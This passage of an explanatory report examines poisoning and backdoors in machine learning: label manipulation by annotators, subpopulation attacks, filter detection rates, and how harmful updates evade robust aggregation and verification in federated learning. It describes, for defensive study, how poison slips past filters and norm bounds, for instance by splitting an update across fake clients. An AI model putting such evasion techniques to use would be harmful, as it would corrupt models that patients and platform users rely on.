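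People disagree far more about toxic comments. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of the comments, including on whether they would be comfortable seeing them on any platform. The researchers deliberately included many borderline comments, so the figure would be lower for randomly selected comments.

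In their pilot survey, the researchers first scored comments with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Raters agreed 90% of the time on comments with the lowest scores, but only about 65% of the time on those with scores between 0.5 and 0.6.

Borderline comments are also the easiest for a dishonest annotator to influence. Suppose five annotators label each comment and the majority decides. One dishonest annotator can determine the result only if the other four split evenly. If each honest annotator is equally likely to choose either label, this happens for 37.5% of comments. If each has a 90% chance of choosing a particular label, it happens for about 5%. An annotator who falsifies only borderline labels would therefore often succeed.

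A platform that dismissed annotators who often disagree with the majority would also remove honest people with a different view. Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, with other factors held constant. People who had experienced harassment were also more likely to call a comment toxic. If the platform dismissed annotators from these groups, its classifier could become worse at recognising abuse of the people it most needs to protect.

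An annotator's disagreements with others across many comments are more informative than a single vote. An honest annotator with strict standards will probably be strict about insults in general. Someone who is strict only about posts supporting one candidate deserves a closer look, although an honest annotator can be politically biased too.

### Errors in one group of patients or posts

Honest disagreement can hide false labels before training, and ordinary differences between groups can hide the errors those labels cause afterward. Jagielski and colleagues studied targeted poisoning of a subpopulation, a group of similar inputs. Their attacker could add training examples but did not know the victim's exact training data or model parameters. The attacker had separate data of the same kind and enough computing power to train a comparable model.

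On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, 126 poisoned examples raised the error rate in one group of images to 74%, while accuracy on the other images stayed about the same. On UTKFace, a dataset of faces, 29 poisoned examples increased the classification error in one group by 50%. These counts of poisoned examples are as small as those Abtahi and colleagues claim, but they apply to selected groups in datasets much smaller than a million images.

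Models often perform worse for some minorities even without an attack, and Jagielski and colleagues believe this makes such groups easier targets. It also helps hide an attack, as in the pneumonia scenario by Abtahi and colleagues. They also cite a real disparity that lasted without any attack, caused by a kidney function formula that included a correction for race. Doctors used the formula for decades, and it systematically delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until its removal in 2022.

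Small groups are also hard to judge statistically. Suppose a model normally misses 10% of pneumonia cases, and the test set includes 20 pneumonia patients from a certain group. The hospital would expect two misses. Six would look suspicious, since six or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But a hospital that tests 50 separate groups of this size has a 43% chance of seeing at least one such result with an unpoisoned model. Testing more patients from the suspicious group would show whether the difference is real, but not whether anyone caused it deliberately.

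In content moderation, an attack can target a single comment. Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025), in *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, tried to make classifiers accept a particular misogynistic comment. They used no trigger phrase. The poisoned examples were comments already in the training data, or paraphrases of them, so a moderator looking for strange wording would have found little.

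The researchers tested the attack on two datasets and found that a small fraction of malicious examples could be enough to get the chosen comment past the classifier. Performance on all other comments barely changed. The attack also worked when they transferred it from one model to another, which matters because an outsider rarely knows which model a platform uses.

One such attack does limited damage, and the attacker has to choose the comment in advance. The attack would be more useful for a slogan or threat that many people intend to repeat word for word. The platform could detect the attack only if its test set included that comment.

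### What automatic filters catch and miss

People cannot check every training example, so developers can use software to look for suspicious ones. Two well-known filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, examine how a trained model represents the examples internally. If the model has learned a backdoor, its representations of images with the trigger are often more similar to one another than to those of clean images with the same label. Spectral signatures looks for unusual examples within a class, and activation clustering divides the class into groups and looks for a suspicious one.

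*RPP* (2026) compares these and other filters on ten backdoor attacks. *BadNets* uses a simple visible trigger, while Narcissus is a clean-label attack. The table shows five of the filters:

| Filter | *BadNets* poison caught | Narcissus poison caught | Clean examples wrongly flagged in the Narcissus test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 9.3% | 26.7% |
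| ASSET | 89.9% | 92.1% | 4.3% |
| SCALE-UP | 100.0% | 67.3% | 19.5% |
| MSPC | 92.2% | 82.4% | 23.6% |

Three more filters caught between 2% and 22% of the Narcissus poison. ASSET caught much more of it, but found only about half of the poison from another attack, Sleeper Agent. Some clean-label attacks are easier to find. Activation clustering caught 78.9% of the poison from SIG, an older clean-label attack. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't simply choose the filter with the best score.

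False alarms are a bigger problem when poison is rare. Activation clustering wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean images when tested against *BadNets*. If it performed equally well on the million X-rays, it would find about 245 of the 250 poisoned images but also flag about 28,000 clean ones. A radiologist reviewing the flagged images would have to check more than a hundred for each poisoned one. The trainer could delete all the flagged images without review, but that would remove genuine but unusual cases, perhaps including patients with rare diseases.

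The filter would probably do worse on such a dataset, because 250 images may be too few to form a recognisable group. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* argues that a filter's success depends on the poisoned share of the target class, and not on the number of poisoned examples or the size of the dataset. If the attacker adds examples to a class, the share is

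$$c = \frac{p}{q + p}$$

Poisoned examples are harder to find in a large class because they make up a smaller share of it. If 500,000 X-rays are labeled "normal", 250 added poisoned images make up only 0.05% of that class. If the attacker adds the same 250 to a rare disease class with 1,000 images, they make up 20% and are much easier to find. An attacker who wants a model to miss a disease can label the poisoned images "normal", which is usually a very common label.

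A filter designed to find a small minority of poisoned examples might also fail when there are too many. In one of the study's tests, on CIFAR-10, half of the target class was poisoned. A safeguard against false alarms could have made the filter ignore the poisoned group because it was so large, but it is unclear from the study whether this happened. The filter raised unexplained false alarms on some runs with entirely clean CIFAR-10 data, but none on clean data from PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays.

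Some filters need examples that the trainer knows to be clean. In the *SCR* tests, these filters received 30 per class. For a dataset with 14 diagnoses, that would be 420 images, which a hospital could collect with reasonable effort. The images would have to come from a trusted source, however, because a radiologist cannot confirm by eye that an image is free of clean-label poison.

Examples of the poison would help even more. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a defender with correctly labelled triggered and ordinary text needed about as many examples to learn the trigger as the attacker needed to plant it, or somewhat more. A hospital that has not yet discovered an attack has no labelled examples of triggered text.

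Filters that look for traces of a trigger are also poorly suited to attacks on a subgroup, which have no trigger. Jagielski and colleagues tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and several defences against other kinds of poisoning, and found that all had limitations against their attack. The poisoned examples were few and closely resembled ordinary training data.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can work for models that classify each case by comparing it with similar ones. One such model, k-nearest neighbours, gives a new X-ray the most common diagnosis among the most similar X-rays in its training data. If an attacker supplies most of the examples from a small group of patients, the model's diagnoses for that group will depend mostly on those examples. A hospital cannot tell from the data alone whether the labels are false or these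 patients really differ from everyone else. It would need outside evidence, such as a laboratory test, the patients' later medical records or a reliable record of who supplied the images.

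## How a harmful update stays hidden in federated learning

A trainer who suspects that a pooled dataset has been poisoned can inspect the records. In federated learning, the X-rays and diagnoses stay at the hospitals, and the server receives only updates, each a list of up to millions of numbers. A radiologist couldn't tell from such a list whether somebody had changed a diagnosis. The server can compare the updates with one another unless the hospitals use secure aggregation.

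### Adding up updates without seeing them

Contributors have good reason to hide their updates, because an update can reveal the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Some of the model's parameters belong to a single word and change only if the user typed that word, so anyone who sees one phone's update can tell which words its owner typed recently. The server doesn't need to see individual updates, because the sum of all updates is enough to train the model.

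Secure aggregation gives the server this sum and hides the parts. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it:

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v} p_{u,v} \pmod R, \qquad p_{u,v} = -p_{v,u}$$

Here $x_u$ is the true value of client $u$, $p_{u,v}$ is the mask it shares with client $v$, and $y_u$ is the number it sends. "Mod $R$" means numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If $R$ is 100, for example, 166 becomes 66 and −19 becomes 81.

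The three hospitals in the earlier example had weighted values of 0.36, 0.12 and 0.09, which added up to a new shared value of 0.57. In hundredths, the weighted values are 36, 12 and 9. Suppose hospitals A and B share the mask 58, A and C share 72, and B and C share 27.

| Hospital | True value | Masks | Masked value | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | +58 +72 | 166 | 66 |
| B | 12 | −58 +27 | −19 | 81 |
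| C | 9 | −72 −27 | −90 | 10 |
| Total | 57 | 0 | 57 | 157, which wraps to 57 |

Each mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel and the total is exact. The number a hospital sends reveals nothing about its true value, because a different set of masks could have turned any true value into 66, 81 or 10.

The masks also protect an attacker. If C sends 4.90 instead of 0.90, as in the earlier example of model poisoning, its weighted value rises from 9 to 49. The server then receives 50 from C instead of 10, and both numbers look random. The total becomes 97, as it would without masks. The server may detect that the model has become worse, but not which hospital caused it.

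If C loses its connection before sending its number, the masks it shares with A and B no longer cancel and the total is useless. Each client therefore splits the secrets behind its masks into pieces beforehand and distributes them among the others. If enough clients remain, they can give the server the pieces it needs to remove those masks from the total. But if C's number is only late, the server could then unmask it when it arrives. To prevent this, each client adds another mask of its own. The remaining clients will help the server remove either C's shared masks or C's own mask, but never both.

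The protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. With about 1,000 phones and a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. In the version that Google later proposed as practical, every client still shares a mask with every other, which uses a lot of resources in large groups. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a successor, SecAgg+, in which each client shares masks with only a few neighbours.

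Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that all clients follow the protocol, but a dishonest client can break it without sending a false value. Clients that use inconsistent masks can leave the server with an arbitrary total, as Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out in *RoFL*.

Many servers may be able to inspect individual updates. Of the nine industry platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, five list no secure aggregation. The researchers therefore object to studies in which attackers greatly enlarge their updates on the assumption that the server can't inspect them. However, three of the five, from OpenMined, ByteDance and Alibaba, list other techniques that can hide individual updates. These include homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up encrypted numbers, and multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing one another their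 inputs. The other two platforms, from Google and Microsoft, are listed only as simulators for experiments. The comparison covers the features each platform offers, not which ones users switch on, so it can't show how often real servers can inspect individual updates.

### Rules that limit outlying updates

A server that can see individual updates can replace plain averaging with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) describes several such rules. In the formulas below, $u_k$ is the update client $k$ proposes to the shared model, $n$ is the number of clients in the round, and $m$ is the number of harmful clients the rule is meant to withstand.

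Norm bounding limits the size of each update. The norm, $\lVert u_k \rVert_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its numbers. If the norm exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the server shrinks the whole update until it equals $\tau$, and then averages as usual:

$$\tilde{u}_k = u_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_k \rVert_2}\right)$$

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter $j$, the server sorts the clients' numbers and takes the middle one:

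$$u_j = \operatorname{median}(u_{1,j}, \dots, u_{n,j})$$

The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. The server discards the $m$ largest and the $m$ smallest numbers and averages the rest. If $u_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest number for parameter $j$, the result is

$$u_j = \frac{1}{n-2m} \sum_{i=m+1}^{n-m} u_{(i),j}$$

Krum compares whole updates. For each client, the server adds up the squared distances to the $n-m-2$ updates most similar to its own, which form the set $N_k$. It then adopts the single update with the smallest sum and ignores all others:

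$$\text{Krum} = u_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\min_{k} \sum_{i \in N_k} \lVert u_k - u_i \rVert_2^2$$

In a variant called Multi-Krum, the server repeats this choice several times and averages the selected updates, so it wastes less honest work.

Norm bounding needs only the length of each update. The other three rules compare clients' updates with one another, which relies on honest updates being more similar to each other than to harmful ones.

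### When the honest hospital is the outlier

Five hospitals with equal amounts of data train a chest X-ray model. One of its parameters determines how strongly the model reacts to a faint pattern caused by a rare lung disease. Hospitals A, B and C are general hospitals that seldom see the disease, and they propose to raise the parameter by 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18. Hospital D is a lung clinic with many such patients, and it proposes to raise the parameter by 0.70. At hospital E, somebody has changed the labels on a few X-rays that show the pattern to "normal", and E proposes to lower the parameter by 0.02.

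The four honest hospitals' proposals average 0.28, which is the result the server should reach. The median of all five proposals is 0.14. D, the specialist clinic, is 0.56 away from the median, while E, which sent the poisoned update, is only 0.16 away. A rule that removes the hospital farthest from the median would therefore remove the clinic and keep the poisoned update.

The table shows the result under each rule if the server expects one harmful client. It also shows the results if E sends −5 instead.

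| Rule | E sends −0.02 | E sends −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.22 | −0.78 |
| Remove the most distant hospital, average the rest | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Norm bounding with a threshold of 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Every rule does better than the plain average against the crude attack, and removing the most distant hospital gives exactly the right answer. But when the change is small, they all do worse than the plain average because they suppress D more than E. The model then reacts too weakly to the pattern that would reveal the rare disease, which harms patients who have it.

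The numbers are invented. A server operator who knew that D was a specialist clinic could make an exception for it, but would then have to trust D more than the others, and a dishonest D could exploit that. A social network for speakers of a minority language would cause the same problem in a federation of moderation models, because its posts would differ from the other networks' even if its moderators labelled them perfectly.

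Real updates contain many more numbers, which makes a small change even harder to see. Suppose an update has a million parameters, and honest hospitals typically differ from the average by 0.01 in each. An honest update is then $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 10$ away from the average. An attacker's update with the same natural variation, plus a change of 0.1 in 100 parameters, would be about 10.05 away. The distances for a children's hospital and a general hospital could easily differ by more than that 0.05.

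### Why heterogeneity sets a limit

Robust rules can fail even without an attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which clients hold either +1 or −1. ("Byzantine" is computer scientists' term for clients that may send anything, through malice or malfunction.) If five honest clients send +1 and six send −1, the average is about −0.09, but the median and Krum both return −1, so nearly half of the clients have no influence. In a test with handwritten digits, unevenly divided among 20 honest clients, the median rule reached about 80% accuracy and plain averaging about 99%, because the median effectively ignored the rarer digits.

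A harmful client can also be impossible to distinguish from an honest one. If several dishonest clients copy an honest client's update, the server counts that client's patients several times, and no measure of distance can separate the copies from the original.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a server cannot always distinguish a harmful update from an honest but unusual one. For example, four of five hospitals might send 0.10 while the fifth sends 0.70. The right average is 0.22 if the fifth hospital is honest and 0.10 if it is an attacker. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, which will be off by at least 0.06 in one of them.

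The theorem states that for any training method there are sets of clients for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\hat{x}) - f(x^{*})\big] \;\geq\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\,\zeta^{2}}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model's average error on the honest clients' data, $\hat{x}$ is the trained model, $x^{*}$ is the best possible model, and $\delta$ is the share of harmful clients. Heterogeneity is limited by $\zeta^2$, the maximum average squared difference between an honest client's gradient (the direction in which its data would move the model) and the average honest gradient. The number $\mu$ describes how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and $\Omega$ means "at least some fixed multiple of".

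The unavoidable error grows in proportion to the share of harmful clients and to $\zeta^2$, the heterogeneity of the honest ones. If typical differences between honest hospitals double, $\zeta^2$ and the bound quadruple. Neither longer training nor a better aggregation rule can push the error below this bound. The bound falls to zero if there are no harmful clients or if the honest clients' data are all alike.

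The theorem covers the worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues also found conditions under which it doesn't apply. A model with enough parameters may be able to fit every honest client's data at once. As training approaches that point, the honest clients' updates shrink toward zero and become more alike, so an attacker's update stands out. Training can then reach the best model if few enough clients are harmful.

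Karimireddy and colleagues consider the condition realistic for large modern models. That claim is less convincing when honest contributors contradict each other. If one Mastodon server labels a joke "harmless" and another labels the same joke "abusive", no classifier that uses only the text can match both labels. The analysis also concerns a model's overall accuracy and leaves out backdoors and attacks on small groups, which matter most when an attacker wants to stay hidden.

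Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing to make existing rules work better on uneven data. The server divides the updates at random into small groups, averages each group, and applies the median or Krum to the averages. The averages resemble each other more than the original updates do, but one bad update can spoil its whole group's average. With five hospitals in groups of at most two, a single bad update spoils one of the three averages, which raises the bad share from one-fifth to one-third.

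*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) objects that an unlucky random grouping may not reduce the differences at all, and an attacker could do the most damage in those rounds. It proposes instead replacing each update with an average of the updates nearest to it. In the lung clinic example, this wouldn't help D. If each average covers four hospitals, D is too far away to be included in the averages for A, B, C or E, and all four averages are 0.10.

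An attacker who knows how the server recognises outliers can also keep an update within the accepted range. Karimireddy and colleagues report that such attacks have broken most earlier robust aggregation rules.

### Checking an update that the server can't see

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the dilemma with three hospitals that train a model on brain scans. If the hospitals send readable updates, the server can look for malformed ones but might reconstruct patients' data. Masking the updates makes that data safer, but the server then can't tell a malicious update from an honest one.

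A partial way out is for each client to prove that its hidden update meets a condition. RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, does this for norm bounds. Each client first turns every number in its update into a commitment, a code that conceals the number but prevents the client from later pretending that it was a different one. Commitments can be added up without opening them. In a simple type,

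$$C(a, s)\; C(b, t) = C(a + b,\; s + t)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two clients' numbers and $s$ and $t$ are random numbers that conceal them. By multiplying all the commitments, the server obtains a commitment to the total, and it can open this one without opening the others. The client also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the hidden numbers stay below the bound and reveals nothing else about them. The server rejects an update whose proof fails.

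The server still has to choose the bound. Honest updates usually shrink as training progresses, so a fixed bound that is right at the beginning becomes too loose later. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients report the norms of their updates and that the server set the bound at 1.5 times the median. Using the median rather than the average means that a few attackers can hardly shift the bound by reporting huge norms. The researchers think that revealing the norms gives away little private information.

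Proving that an update's norm is within bounds takes a lot of computing time and data. For an update of 262,000 parameters, a client with a powerful computer needed 157 seconds to produce the proof, and one with a weak computer needed 514 seconds. The client had to upload 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without protection, and the server spent about 20 seconds checking each client. These times and upload sizes rise in proportion to the number of parameters. For an image model with 26 million parameters, the powerful computer would need more than four hours per round and would have to upload about 7.5 gigabytes, which a hospital could perhaps manage but a phone could not.

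RoFL can save time by checking a random sample of the parameters. The server picks the sample after the client has committed to its values, so the client can't change only the ones that will be checked. Sampling cut the time for a related check, which requires every parameter to stay within a range, from 154 seconds to 9. Training an image model of 273,000 parameters took about six hours with the faster check, compared with one hour under secure aggregation alone. The sample might miss an attack that changes only a few parameters.

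Later systems are faster. Zhu and colleagues criticised an earlier system, EIFFeL, for spending 161 seconds on proofs for 10,000 parameters when training took 7.6 seconds. In their own system, RiseFL, a client proves statements about a limited number of random combinations of parameters, rather than a bound on every parameter. Together, these combinations give a good estimate of the update's norm. RiseFL used up to 53 times less client computing time than RoFL and up to 164 times less than EIFFeL. This faster check gives a weaker guarantee, since an update slightly over the bound may pass, although a grossly oversized one almost certainly won't.

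*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness. In RoFL, a client that tampers with the masks can force the server to abandon the round and start again with other clients, so a persistent attacker could hold up training. Armadillo removes the cheating clients and completes the sum in three exchanges of messages, while the best comparable system needed 9 to 13. Each client spends about 15 seconds on proofs and sends 660 kilobytes for an update of roughly 16,000 numbers. The system is meant for small models, and the paper explicitly excludes large language models.

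Other designs check more than an update's size. In *SLVR* (2025), several parties jointly calculate how well each client's update performs on validation data from other clients, without revealing the update or the data. This accuracy test can catch a harmful update of normal size. But like a distance test, it has trouble with heterogeneity, because the lung clinic's update might perform badly on data from general hospitals.

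*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) instead lets the server see every update in readable form, so it can apply a robust rule, but requires it to prove to the clients that it combined the updates correctly. This would suit hospitals that trust their coordinator with the updates but want evidence that nobody there has altered the result. It does not help phone owners who want to hide their typing from the server.

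None of these proofs shows that a diagnosis is true. Hospital E's update of −0.02 would satisfy any reasonable bound, and E could honestly prove that it does. Hospital D's 0.70 would fail a bound of 0.20 unless D shrank the update first. Ma and colleagues state that malicious clients in Armadillo can still misreport their values within the allowed range.

### Who is behind a harmful update

The same harmful update can come from a dishonest hospital or from an honest one whose records someone has altered. The difference affects which checks could work.

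| Situation | Who intends the harm | Does the client train correctly? | What a server might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious client | Whoever controls the client | Not necessarily | An oversized or unusual update |
| Client with tampered data | Someone with access to its records | Yes | An update like that of an unusual hospital |
| Many fake clients | One party behind all of them | Not necessarily | Many similar updates, each of normal size |
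| Honest clients with poisoned data | Someone who supplied data to them | Yes | Perhaps nothing, if all updates shift together |

A malicious client controls its training software as well as its data, so it can carry out model poisoning. Norm bounds are most useful here because they stop a single client from dominating the average with a very large update.

If an analyst at an honest hospital falsifies diagnoses, the software still runs as intended, and the hospital could prove that it carried out every step of the training correctly. Its managers would cooperate with an investigation, unlike those of a malicious client, but they may not know that the diagnoses were falsified.

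An attacker with many fake clients can get around limits on each client's update. Suppose the server averages updates from 1,000 clients and allows each to change a parameter by at most 0.2. One client can shift the average by at most 0.0002, but 50 clients acting together can shift it by 0.01. In experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, an attacker with several clients split an enlarged update among them so that each part needed less enlargement, and bounds became less effective as the number of clients grew. If the fake clients outnumber the honest ones, the attacker can also control the median of the updates.

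Opening 50 fake hospitals would be much harder than setting up 50 small social-media servers. Secure aggregation makes fake participants harder to detect, because the central server can't compare individual updates to find 50 that are suspiciously alike.

A server's hardest case is when every client is honest. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes malicious clients from malicious users, who never take part in the training. It studies organisations that jointly train a language model on questions and answers collected from users or other outside sources. A malicious user can plant poisoned examples in those sources, and honest organisations may collect them unknowingly. Many defences assume that fewer than half of the clients hold poisoned data. If all the clients do, the poison shifts every update in the same direction, and the server has no outlier to remove.

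Hospitals can also share a source of errors, such as the ready-made first outlines in FeTS. Discarding a hospital's whole update would be wasteful, because most of its records would be sound.

Spreading poisoned examples across clients also makes them harder for each client to find. In the earlier example of a million X-rays from 50 hospitals, spreading the 250 bad images evenly would put five in each hospital. A hospital that checked 240 of its 20,000 images at random would have only a 6% chance of including a bad one. Automatic filters also work less well, because they need enough poisoned examples to recognise them as a group. Zhao and colleagues divided a dataset among ten clients, with a tenth of the examples poisoned, and had each client run a recent filter on its own share. The filter caught only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples, and on some clients it missed them all or flagged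 many clean ones.

Zhao and colleagues let the clients cooperate to find poisoned examples. Each client groups its examples by the changes they would cause in the model and sends the server a summary of its main group, but no examples. The server compares the summaries and helps the clients decide which groups are suspicious. This method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples in their tests. Zhao and colleagues assume that all clients are honest and willing to clean their data, so a federation that might also include malicious clients would need further defences.

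### Tracing the harm afterwards

Suppose a hospital discovers, a year after training, that the shared model misses tuberculosis in young patients. If the federation used secure aggregation, the server never had individual updates to inspect, only the totals from each round. If the hospitals sent readable updates, the server may have deleted them after each round.

A small federation could store each hospital's updates. At four bytes per parameter, an update of 26 million parameters takes up about 100 megabytes, so 49 hospitals would produce about 5 gigabytes per round. But the archive would need almost as much protection as patients' records, because updates can reveal the data used to compute them. In a federation of millions of phones, the server often keeps no identifier linking an update to a device.

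In *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026) regard the lack of reliable audit trails as a major gap in federated systems for health care. They propose recording a digital fingerprint of every update and a trust rating for each client on a blockchain. A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered a stored update since training. However, an investigator still needs the update itself to examine its contents, and a way to recognise which update did the harm.

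A harmful update is hard to recognise because each round builds on the last. A poisoned update in round 20 changes the shared model that every hospital downloads in round 21. The honest hospitals then calculate their own updates from the altered model, and some of these may weaken the harmful change while others leave it intact. By round 100, the model's parameters combine thousands of contributions and contain no record of which hospital changed them.

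The client that sent a harmful update may also have left long before anyone notices the effect. Lycklama and colleagues found that errors planted on common types of image almost disappeared within a few rounds, because honest clients kept training on correct examples. Errors on rare types lasted much longer, for at least 200 rounds in one test with handwritten digits, because hardly any honest clients had examples that would correct them. An attacker would have the same advantage when targeting a rare disease or an uncommon dialect.

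An investigator could retrain the model without one hospital and see whether the error disappears. With 49 hospitals, this might take 49 full training runs. The test would also fail if two hospitals had each contributed enough poison to cause the error alone. Leaving out an honest specialist clinic might also change the model more than leaving out the attacker.

Even if the evidence points to one hospital, the updates can't show who was responsible. A falsified diagnosis and an honest mistake on the same X-ray produce the same update. An investigator would have to compare the hospital's training labels with its original reports and find out who changed the labels, but those records are at the hospital, where the server can't access them.

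## How much harm a malicious client can do

The harm caused by malicious clients varies widely between experiments. In some, a single malicious hospital ruins the shared model, while in others dozens of malicious phones lower its accuracy by only a few percentage points. The studies differ in how many clients they simulate, how often the attacker takes part and what the attacker wants, so a result for phones may not apply to a federation of hospitals.

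### The case that researchers overstated the risk

In 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, were the first to argue systematically that the danger from malicious clients was exaggerated. Published attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious, and some defences allowed for 50%. An app like Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. Even at $25 each, the phones alone would cost more than $6 billion.

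The researchers consider much smaller shares realistic. They think an attacker might poison the data on up to 0.1% of phones, but the updates from at most 0.01%, because altering updates requires breaking into each phone's software. For Gboard, 0.01% would still be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to compromise. The attacker would also have to avoid malware checks and keep up with changes to the app. A team that could do all this might prefer to steal passwords or commit advertising fraud.

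The researchers simulated these shares on three datasets, with plain averaging and no defence:

| Dataset | Simulated clients | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

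These losses are modest compared with earlier papers' claims that one malicious client could stop plain averaging from producing a working model. But the figures are not entirely reliable. Elsewhere in the paper, the FEMNIST losses are about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, which reverses which attack does more damage. The CIFAR-10 result for model poisoning is also hard to interpret, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

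The researchers also measured harm in a way that favours the defender, by recording the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. They note that with plain averaging, a single poisoned update can be large enough to stop all further learning. In the FEMNIST simulation, the server picked 50 of the 34,000 clients in each of 500 training rounds. If three or four clients were malicious, the server would pick one of them about once every 200 rounds. The model could therefore reach a good accuracy before the first attack, and that would remain its recorded score even if the attack then ruined the model. A server that saved and tested earlier versions could go back to a good one, but without such tests it might release a broken model.

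Simple defenses removed most of the remaining harm. With norm bounding, which shrinks oversized updates, the attacks generally lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of clients were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

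A cap on how much data each client may use also worked well against data poisoning. A client with more mislabelled data returns a larger and more harmful update, so the researchers first gave each malicious client 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples. Honest clients had an average of about 20 examples each in FEMNIST and 50 in CIFAR-10. When the researchers limited malicious clients to 100 times the honest average, the attacks had little effect on either dataset. An app can enforce this cap on someone who only tampers with the data, but not on someone who has rewritten the app.

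For hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely more on argument than on experiment. An outsider would have to control a hospital's professionally maintained systems throughout training to poison its updates. The researchers contrast this with ordinary data breaches, in which intruders steal information without altering the systems. A hospital that deliberately attacked its partners would break its contract, and would risk prosecution if it hacked the system. They conclude that model poisoning is not a practical threat among hospitals or banks.

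In a simulation of data poisoning in a federation of 50 organisations, the attackers were the organisations' customers or patients. The malicious patients were either spread evenly over all the organisations or concentrated in a few. Neither attack had a noticeable effect, because honest data far outweighed the poison. An analyst who can relabel a hospital's whole export has much more control than a few patients do. The contract argument doesn't cover such an analyst, because an employee can act without the hospital's knowledge.

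All these results concern untargeted poisoning. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled data too weak to lower general accuracy can still plant a backdoor, even in a federation with advanced defences. They also cite an experiment in which one attacker made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify a chosen input every time. A federation that withstands untargeted poisoning could therefore still be exposed to these targeted attacks, which are the hardest to notice.

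### Backdoors under less favourable conditions

In a March 2026 study of backdoors, Chen and colleagues simulated 100 clients, with the server picking 10 at random in each round. They used plain averaging with no defence. They made between 1% and 10% of the clients malicious and call this range practical, but it is 10 to 1,000 times the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

The researchers compared an ideal setting, in which clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections, with one in which all three varied from client to client. They used two image, two text and two tabular datasets. One of the tabular datasets, Texas100, contains 67,330 hospital discharge records, from which a model predicts which of 100 common procedures a patient had.

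In the ideal setting, several backdoors worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets. With uneven clients, they weakened most on the tabular records. Three of the four attacks tested on Texas100 had much lower success rates, whatever the share of malicious clients. On Purchase100, an attack called Replace largely failed. But several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles. Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger.

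The fourth attack on Texas100, EdgeCase, kept working with little loss of normal accuracy. It targets unusual inputs, where planted errors also lasted longest in experiments by Lycklama and colleagues. This is the most worrying result for hospitals because the records of patients with rare conditions are also unusual inputs.

The text results are relevant to content moderation because a toxicity classifier is also a text classifier. But sorting news articles by topic is a much clearer task than deciding whether a comment is abusive, and the researchers didn't test on a moderation dataset.

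The preprint does not specify the triggers, the labels the attacker wanted or how much of each malicious client's data was poisoned, so readers cannot judge how demanding the attacks were. It also describes untargeted attacks without reporting their results, and it leaves privacy attacks to future work.

Why some backdoors weakened is also unclear. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to random selection, but the two settings they describe differ only in how uneven the clients are. Replace normally works by greatly enlarging the attacker's update, which the researchers rule out as too conspicuous. Its failure on Purchase100 may therefore be due more to that restriction than to random selection.

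### A phone chosen at random and a hospital in every round

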